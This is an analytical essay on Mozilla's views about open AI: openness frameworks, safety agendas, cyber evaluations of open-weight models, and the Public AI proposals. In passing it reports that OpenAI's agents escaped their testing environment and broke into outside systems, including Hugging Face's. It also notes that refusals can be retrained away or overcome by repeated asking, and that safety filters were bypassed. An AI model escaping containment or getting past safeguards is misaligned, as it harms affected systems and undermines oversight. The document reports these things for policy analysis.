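After the Joint Statement, Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics tried to work out what "open" and "safe" should mean. They brought together more than 40 people in February 2024 for the first Columbia Convening. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) explains why the usual definition of open source software fits AI badly. With ordinary software, someone who has the source code can understand and change the program. A model also depends on its training data, training code and weights, and it isn't obvious which of these counts as the source.

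Their framework treats openness as a matter of degree for each component. A developer might publish the weights, keep the data private and release only part of the code. The framework also separates the model from the system around it, which includes the user interface, content filters and hardware. It does not prescribe a correct level of openness. In 2026 the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published a version of the work, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, by François, Surman, LeCun and others. Surman promoted it in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (2026) as a shared vocabulary for weighing choices about openness case by case.

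The second convening, in San Francisco on November 19, 2024, drew over 45 participants and produced a research agenda on safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) sets out five directions and openly describes the gaps.

| Research direction | Gaps they admitted |
|---|---|
| **Participation:** letting affected communities help to shape safety tools | Too few ways for the people most harmed by AI to take part |
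| **Content filters:** classifiers that adapt to new uses and media | Existing filters mostly handle English text in chatbots |
| **Safety tools for open systems:** mapping what developers have and need | Few tools to monitor models in use, and no open benchmark for child safety |
| **Agents:** requirements for AI that acts on a user's behalf | Weak defences against instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, and against attacks built from several steps |
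| **Definitions of harm:** finding what current lists leave out | Too little attention to people who are affected by a system but don't use it |

The agenda was most useful to well-meaning developers who build products on open models and need a filter. It covered accidents and misuse by people with little skill, but left deliberate attacks by skilled adversaries for later work. François and colleagues acknowledged that this omitted important risks. Safety-focused researchers fear skilled adversaries most, so the agenda addressed only part of their case.

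### Whether safety belongs to the whole system

Participants in both convenings argued that safety depends on the whole system, not just the model. A model asked to write a friendly email with a link can't check whether the link leads to a party invitation or a phishing site, but the recipient's mail filter can. In cases like this, making the model refuse more often would annoy honest users and barely slow down criminals.

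The claim that safety depends on the whole system is less reassuring when someone downloads a model and runs it alone, because that person then designs the system. Suppose someone wants help breaking into a hospital's network. On a developer's servers, filters can block the request or the answer, the model can refuse, and the company can close the account. On the person's own computer, only the refusal is left, and further training can remove it.

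Recent tests suggest that the attacker may not need the training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but it complied after the testers asked again a few times.

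Two kinds of protection still work after someone downloads a model. The first is outside the attacker's computer. Hospitals can fix their software, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. This supports Mozilla's side. The second is in the model itself, because a model can't easily provide knowledge that was never in its training data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing harmful material from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences added later, though it may also remove some useful abilities. François and colleagues mostly left this kind of work out of their agenda because they were writing for people who adapt finished models. The system argument is right that context determines much of the harm, but anyone who obtains a model's weights also obtains its dangerous capabilities.

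### Whether scrutiny helps defenders more than attackers

Mozilla has long argued that public code is safer because more people can find its flaws. Firefox was an unusually good test of that argument in 2026. According to Mozilla's account, quoted in Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), a scan with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148, and an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150 that April. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

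The quality of AI-written bug reports also improved sharply. Mozilla's engineers recalled in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) that only months earlier, most such reports had been "unwanted slop" that took more effort to check than to produce. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, now thought that defenders looking for bugs could "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*.

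This is good evidence that AI can help defenders, but weaker evidence for open models. Anyone could read Firefox's code, yet one of the bugs had been there for 20 years, so public access had not been enough to get it fixed. The model that found the flaws was closed, and Anthropic had restricted it to a handful of organisations. Mozilla could repair its browser before most attackers had a comparable tool. If Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, attackers could have started looking for the flaws at the same time as Mozilla.

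However, restricting access can hinder defenders, who can use someone else's model only as far as its owner allows. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents left their testing environment and broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. According to Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026), Hugging Face could not deal with the intrusion using closed models from US developers, so it used a Chinese open-weight model to help analyse and contain it.

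Scrutiny also works differently on weights than on code. An engineer who finds a bug in Firefox can write a fix, and Mozilla can send it to users automatically. Researchers with a model's weights can study its internal workings, as AISI does, but they can't withdraw the faulty copies. They can also use what they learn against other models. Surman told the Senate that researchers had used open models to find a way past closed chatbots' safety filters, and he counted this as a benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the same possibility as a risk. Whether it helps or harms depends on who finds the weakness first and how quickly the closed developer can fix it.

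The time defenders have depends on how far open models trail closed ones. In AISI's tests of specific hacking skills, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it matched a model almost seven months older. One of those attacks had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

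AISI cautioned that these results do not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large advance that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model released later in the summer, outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at exploiting software flaws. Kimi K3 did not refuse to help with attacks. A head start of a few months is enough for Firefox, which updates itself, but is much less useful to a hospital that lacks the staff or money to update its old equipment. On this evidence, releasing the strongest hacking models to defenders first is safer than publishing them immediately, provided access reaches well beyond a few large organisations.

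### Concentration or proliferation

Mozilla worries more about a few companies controlling AI, while safety-focused researchers worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to everyone. In July 2026, Mozilla and 24 other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter responding to talk in Washington of restricting open models. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", since attackers can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they go wrong.

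They also conceded more than the Joint Statement had. In 2023 it answered worries about misuse by saying that people abuse proprietary technology too. By 2026 Mozilla was endorsing the view that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Both sides now describe the danger in nearly the same words, but they disagree about whether it ever justifies a ban.

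The company Mozilla kept had changed as well. The first signatories included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on. By August 2 there were 235, among them Amazon and OpenAI, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. In 2023 Surman had warned senators that powerful companies could use openness "as a facade" to advance their own interests. Their support doesn't make the argument wrong, but it does make it harder to present open weights as a threat to the largest companies. (Whether openness reduces corporate power in practice is a question for the Public AI agenda.)

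Concentration is harder to measure than hacking skill, and there is no equivalent of AISI's tests for it. But its harms are usually slower, and governments have some means of undoing them, such as competition law, while no law can retrieve a model that thousands of people have already copied. That is a strong reason to treat proliferation as the greater danger, but only for the few models that could help cause a catastrophe. A rule that covered all models would strengthen the incumbents for little gain in safety.

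### Present and future harm

In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Mozilla described the harms the bill addressed as "as of now theoretical". That is no longer true of cyberattacks. Mythos Preview can carry out multi-stage attacks on networks by itself, and OpenAI's agents broke into real systems without anyone asking them to. The breach was a small loss of control at a company that mostly keeps its models closed, so it doesn't show that closed development is safe. Catastrophic biological misuse has not happened, but in 2025 several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models had crossed a danger threshold.

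Mozilla's complaint that attention to future risks crowds out present harms still has some merit. François and colleagues gave the example of medical transcription tools that insert invented remarks into patients' records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that companies give less attention in their safety frameworks to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual sexual images. But open models also contribute to some present harms. Someone who runs an open image generator on their own computer can switch off its filters and make such images of a classmate, so concern about present harms doesn't always favour openness.

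### Agreement on independent checks

Both camps want outsiders to examine powerful models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that developers give auditors full access before publishing weights, or release a model to gradually larger groups. Mozilla had funded work on audit tools for years, and its August letter did not oppose the yearly third-party audits that SB 1047 would have required. Researchers from both camps also want some of the same tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an agenda from the safety-focused side, includes methods for tracing harmful models and testing whether a model stays safe after someone deliberately retrains it.

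An audit would not settle what a developer should do if its model failed. Bengio and his allies would expect the developer to hold the model back. Neither the Joint Statement nor the 2026 letter names a capability so dangerous that a developer should keep a model's weights private. Mozilla supports audits, but until it names such a capability, it is unclear whether any finding could persuade it that a model should stay closed.

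## Public AI, from the 2024 paper to 2026

The open models that Mozilla defended mostly came from large companies, which could stop releasing them at any time. In *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone* (September 2024), Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman proposed a supply that would not depend on large companies. Governments, nonprofits and sympathetic companies would build AI for public purposes, alongside the commercial industry. Marda told Tech Brew that his time working on technology policy at the White House had shaped the idea (*Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*, 2024).

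### Why the market would leave gaps

Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI*, the official summary of the paper, predicts that a purely commercial industry will favour "a narrow set of profitable applications" and leave socially valuable work underfunded. The launch post, Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), gave three examples of such work: detecting illegal mines, helping citizens deliberate, and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. Marda and his co-authors also objected to the concentration of power. Even if the market produced all of these, a few companies would still choose what to build, and everyone else would have no alternative if they chose badly.

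The mining example suits the argument well because people who live beside an illegal gold mine are not going to buy satellite software. Trial matching is a weaker example because drug companies need patients for their trials, and several firms already sell software to find them.

Mozilla defines Public AI as an ecosystem of initiatives that promote public goods, public orientation and public use at every step of AI development and deployment. The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good* explains the three terms. Public goods are resources open to anyone, from computing power and data to finished tools. Public orientation means starting from the needs of people and communities, especially those the market overlooks. Public use means prioritizing applications in the public interest.

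This describes a whole ecosystem and doesn't set a minimum standard for individual projects. But according to Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation that analysed the paper, Marda and his co-authors warned that public goods without public orientation could reproduce the harms of today's industry. A free model that nobody adapts to a neglected need would therefore fall short.

### A mine detector, layer by layer

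Mozilla's mining example refers to Amazon Mining Watch, an open source project by the Pulitzer Center, Earth Genome and Amazon Conservation. It launched in 2022 with a single snapshot of the Amazon, and the Mozilla Foundation supported a later upgrade.

The data come from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose images are free to use. Boyda (2026) explains in *Amazon Mining Watch* that the model is a group of neural networks that the team trained from scratch to recognise the scars of open-pit mining. For each patch of an image, it estimates the probability that somebody is mining there.

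Networks like these need far less computing than a chatbot, but someone has to pay to process data for the whole Amazon basin whenever the team updates the map. A public computing scheme could cover that cost. Mozilla's example was the US government's National AI Research Resource pilot, which gives researchers data and processing time. The pilot was partly private, since it relied on companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia to provide these resources.

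The tool is a public map that journalists and activists can use without knowing how the model works. They also do some of the work. The Pulitzer Center (2024) put the model's accuracy at 99.2%, on parcels of about sixty acres. If a thousand parcels in a million had mines, and the model had the same error rate for parcels with and without them, it would find 992 of the parcels with mines but also flag nearly 8,000 without. People therefore have to check the results before anyone sends the police or publishes a story.

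The project met all three criteria two years before Mozilla published them. Mozilla added a call for many more projects like it, with steadier funding.

### What Mozilla asked for

Mozilla wanted governments to fund open infrastructure and research, favour public AI when they buy software, enforce competition law and protect the workers who help make AI. It asked developers for open models and tools good enough to compete with private ones. The public could contribute data, suggest uses and choose the resulting products.

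Some of this came from the 2020 plan, which had already called for governments to invest in and buy trustworthy AI. But most of that plan's four levers aimed to change what existing companies did, and if a company refused, campaigners could only press harder. The 2024 paper proposed that they could also build trustworthy AI themselves.

Accountability, one of the two principles of the 2020 plan, became less prominent. None of the three new criteria requires anyone to answer for harm, so a project could fit the definition without giving the people it harmed a way to complain. Mozilla promised to keep supporting accountability work as a necessary complement to Public AI.

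### Who should own, fund and govern it

Other groups were also using the term "public AI." The Public AI Network (2024), a coalition of researchers and advocates, published a paper a month before Mozilla's and credited the phrase to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. In 2025, Bertelsmann Stiftung published a public AI proposal mainly for policymakers.

| Proposal | Who owns it | Who pays | Who decides |
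|---|---|---|---|
| **Mozilla** | A mix of nonprofits, companies and public bodies | Governments and philanthropy, without too much reliance on governments | Many organisations, so that no company or government can decide alone |
| **Public AI Network** | The public where feasible, otherwise bodies that private interests can't capture | States, donors or partnerships at first, then users at cost or with subsidies | The public, for example through a regulator or citizens' assemblies |
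| **Bertelsmann Stiftung** | Public or private bodies, if the public keeps control | Largely the state, with conditions attached to the money | The state coordinates, and communities help to manage shared data and software |

The differences would matter to a hospital that built its appointment system on a public model. Under the Public AI Network's plan, somebody would have to keep the model running permanently, free or at cost, and the public could change its direction. Mozilla's definition guarantees neither, so a nonprofit could release an excellent model for hospitals, run out of money and close. Marda and his co-authors recognised this risk and the opposite one, that Public AI would depend too heavily on governments. Spreading the work among many organisations protects it from a single hostile government, but no organisation is then obliged to keep any particular service running.

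Bertelsmann Stiftung considers public control the minimum requirement for public infrastructure. When comparing the proposals, it counted Mozilla's "public use" criterion as a form of control. That reading is generous, because the criterion concerns what people do with AI, not who runs it. It also criticized Mozilla for having no concrete strategy for escaping dependence on a few suppliers of chips and computing.

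That is a fair criticism, but the foundation's own six-level scale of "publicness" shows how hard it is to avoid relying on large technology companies. OLMo, an unusually open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, reaches only level five because the institute trained it on Google's computers. Spain's Alia reaches level six because a public research centre trained it on a public supercomputer. The foundation concedes that even builders of public data centres have to buy Nvidia's chips.

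### Voices and data

Mozilla's group-wide strategy, *A Vision for AI and Data*, had three pillars: a "public interest counterpoint in AI", financially successful products, and open source building blocks. Together, Mozilla's projects since 2024 have served all three, so only some of them count as Public AI.

Common Voice, which the Foundation runs, fits best. Volunteers read sentences aloud, other volunteers check the recordings, and developers can use them to build software that understands speech. Common Voice was among the projects presented for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. By then it had 30,000 hours of speech from 750,000 people in more than 140 languages, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Mozilla Common Voice* (2025). That averages a little over two minutes per person and about 200 hours per language, although the hours vary widely between languages. Bertelsmann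 Stiftung put Common Voice at level four and noted that datasets can avoid the dependence on commercial computing that limits models.

However, a large company can use open recordings as freely as a village school can. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that as generative AI grew, some communities began to ask who benefited from the data they had given away. The Foundation responded by opening the Mozilla Data Collective, its first social enterprise, in November 2025. Communities can use it to share their data openly, sell it, restrict its use to research or education, or limit access to certain countries.

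The Data Collective improves public orientation but weakens public goods somewhat. When a community charges for its recordings, it gains bargaining power, but students who can't pay lose access. The definition gives neither goal priority. Mozilla left the choice to the people who made the data, which is consistent with its older principle of agency.

The Foundation also kept asking governments for Public AI, with fewer staff after the layoffs of November 2024. In *Add Your Name*, its petition for the AI Impact Summit in India, it demanded "AI as a public good", fair markets and enforceable rules. A petition can show support but can't win funding from a summit, which has no budget to grant. In Paris, France and its partners made the larger commitment, launching Current AI, a public-interest AI organisation, with an initial $400 million.

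### Tools, a report and a browser

Mozilla's startup, Mozilla.ai, makes tools for developers. Surman and Moez Draief, who led the company, wrote in Fortune (2023) that they wanted an open source toolkit for AI that was "trustworthy by default". They also imagined a cheap cloud platform that a cooperative of developers might own. The company's later work was more modest. Its product any-llm lets programmers switch between models from different providers without rewriting their software. The tool is a public good, but most of its users will be ordinary businesses.

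In July 2026 Mozilla published *The State of Open Source AI*, a report on the open models such tools depend on, and updated it in September. The report found that the best open model trailed the best closed model by only three points on a general index of capability, at 60% of the price. On long tasks, open models were about four months behind. However, Mozilla used "open" to mean only open-weight. None of the sixteen notable releases it examined came with the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source. In his introduction, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, praised a Swiss public consortium that had published its model's weights, data and training code.

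The Mozilla Corporation's partnership with Mistral was announced on September 16, 2026. Users can now choose one of Mistral's models to run Smart Window, an optional Firefox feature that opens an AI panel beside the page. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the Corporation's chief executive, presented the deal as a defence against a few closed-model companies controlling the browser, the search engine and the AI. Downes tried Smart Window while writing *Mozilla and Mistral* (2026), and it gave a wrong answer to his first question, which was who wrote the page.

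The deal gives Firefox users another choice, which would have been progress under the 2020 plan. But it isn't Public AI in the 2024 paper's sense, because Mistral is a commercial company and a general browsing assistant doesn't meet a need that the market neglects.

### The Canadian project

A day later, Mozilla announced a project that comes closer. It is working with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, on free software that lets an organisation run open models on its own machines. Mila leads the technical work. Mozilla put in the first $5 million, which it announced in the name of Mozilla as a whole rather than the Foundation or the Corporation. Hypertec, a Canadian hardware company, added $1 million, and Canada's government promised support.

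The project has two parts. One is a published standard for how the pieces of an AI system connect, so that an organisation can replace any piece with a better one. The other is a working version that anyone can install. Mozilla gave the example of a small manufacturer whose staff could use a private assistant to search manuals and old project files without sending those documents to an outside company.

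The software would be a public good, and charities, hospitals and small firms without AI engineers are a reasonable choice of beneficiaries. Public use is less certain, because the manufacturer's assistant serves the manufacturer. *Mila and Mozilla announce plans to build open-source AI for businesses* (Nichols, 2026) also describes the project as AI for businesses.

### Whether open models reach people

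The Canadian project also responds to a criticism from people who broadly share Mozilla's aims. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *If open source is to win, it must go public*, argued that a model's weights are "inert" until someone pays for processors, adapts the model, connects it to other software and keeps it running. They compared open AI to a library whose books are free but whose catalogue has grown so large that visitors must hire a private guide. Governments sometimes pay to train models but rarely to run them.

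Tan and colleagues' download figures from May 2025 show how much people rely on companies even for free models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had 6 million downloads a month, while EleutherAI's Pythia had 900,000 and a comparable OLMo model had 29,000. They wanted public funding to cover the whole life of a model and publicly accountable institutions to host it.

Mozilla agreed in principle from the start. Its launch post said that making some AI resources more accessible was not enough. In 2026 it reported that 79% of developers who add AI features use open models, but that only 53% of teams reach production, and it blamed cost, security, integration and maintenance. Without the same figure for closed models, it is hard to tell how much of this is due to openness. The software from Mila and Mozilla should help with integration and maintenance, but it doesn't supply the hardware.

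Tan and colleagues identified another drawback of running models locally. A company that hosts a chatbot can learn from millions of conversations and improve the next version, but if ten thousand organisations each run their own copy, the lessons from each copy stay with the organisation running it. Private local AI therefore leaves incumbents with the feedback loop that Mozilla described in its 2020 account of monopoly. A data cooperative could pool some of the feedback from local models with users' consent, and the Data Collective gives Mozilla some experience of arranging that.

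### Whether openness helps large companies

A harder criticism came from David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Signal Foundation president Meredith Whittaker. In *Open (For Business)* (2023), they found that companies often used "open" more as marketing than as a technical description. They published a later version in *Nature* in 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. They accepted that openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend AI systems, but found that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power, and that companies can use it to strengthen their position.

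PyTorch, the free software that many developers use to build models, shows how this can happen. Meta created PyTorch and still plays a leading role in it. Outside developers improve it at no cost to Meta, and new engineers arrive already trained in the company's tools. PyTorch also works most smoothly with Nvidia's software for its chips, so a startup that builds on free code may still buy from Nvidia or rent from Amazon.

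Mozilla replies that openness has to come with other measures, which is why the 2024 paper also proposed competition enforcement and public investment. An essay from the AI Now Institute, where West works, supported Mozilla's call for Public AI on those terms. It described openness as a tool rather than a cure, and recommended that governments attach conditions to their funding so that it doesn't enrich large private labs. Tan and colleagues acknowledged the same danger in their proposal, since Meta would gain if taxpayers paid to run its models.

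Both sides are right about different parts of the industry. Suppose a hospital replaces a closed chatbot with an open model on rented servers. It no longer depends on one AI company, and it can move to another host if the price goes up. This gives it more bargaining power, and the narrow gap in Mozilla's 2026 report suggests that it would lose little quality. But its money now goes to a cloud provider, quite possibly Amazon or Microsoft. Open models weaken control over models and can increase demand for chips and computing, which helps explain why Nvidia and Microsoft signed the same letter as Mozilla that summer.

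### Five million dollars against $740 billion

The capital spending plans that Fortune reported in October 2026 for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta total roughly $740 billion for the year. Mozilla's $5 million for the Canadian project, if in US dollars, is about 1/148,000 of that.

The comparison exaggerates the mismatch in some ways. The companies' total includes warehouses, ordinary cloud computing and data centres. Mila and Mozilla are not trying to build data centres, and their software will run models that others have already paid to train. The comparison also leaves out Canada's contribution and Mozilla's other projects. A broader measure of public effort is the 2024 paper's figure of more than $850 million for public AI labs over five years, or about $170 million a year. The four companies' planned spending for 2026 is still more than 4,000 times that annual amount.

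At this size, Public AI can't do everything its supporters hope for. The Public AI Network wants a public option to set a floor for price and quality across the market, as a postal service can for parcels. This works only if it can serve customers who leave private companies, which requires data centres on a scale only governments could pay for.

A small project can do more where its costs don't grow with the number of users, or where nobody else is trying. Once Mila and Mozilla have written a good standard, it costs them no more for a million organisations to follow it than for ten. A few hundred hours of recordings can make speech software possible in a language that no large company has a commercial reason to support. Amazon Mining Watch covers an entire rainforest with free images and fairly small models. The standard has the widest potential reach of the three, but it will be of little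 use unless other developers adopt it. In September 2026, Mila and Mozilla were still inviting partners to join.
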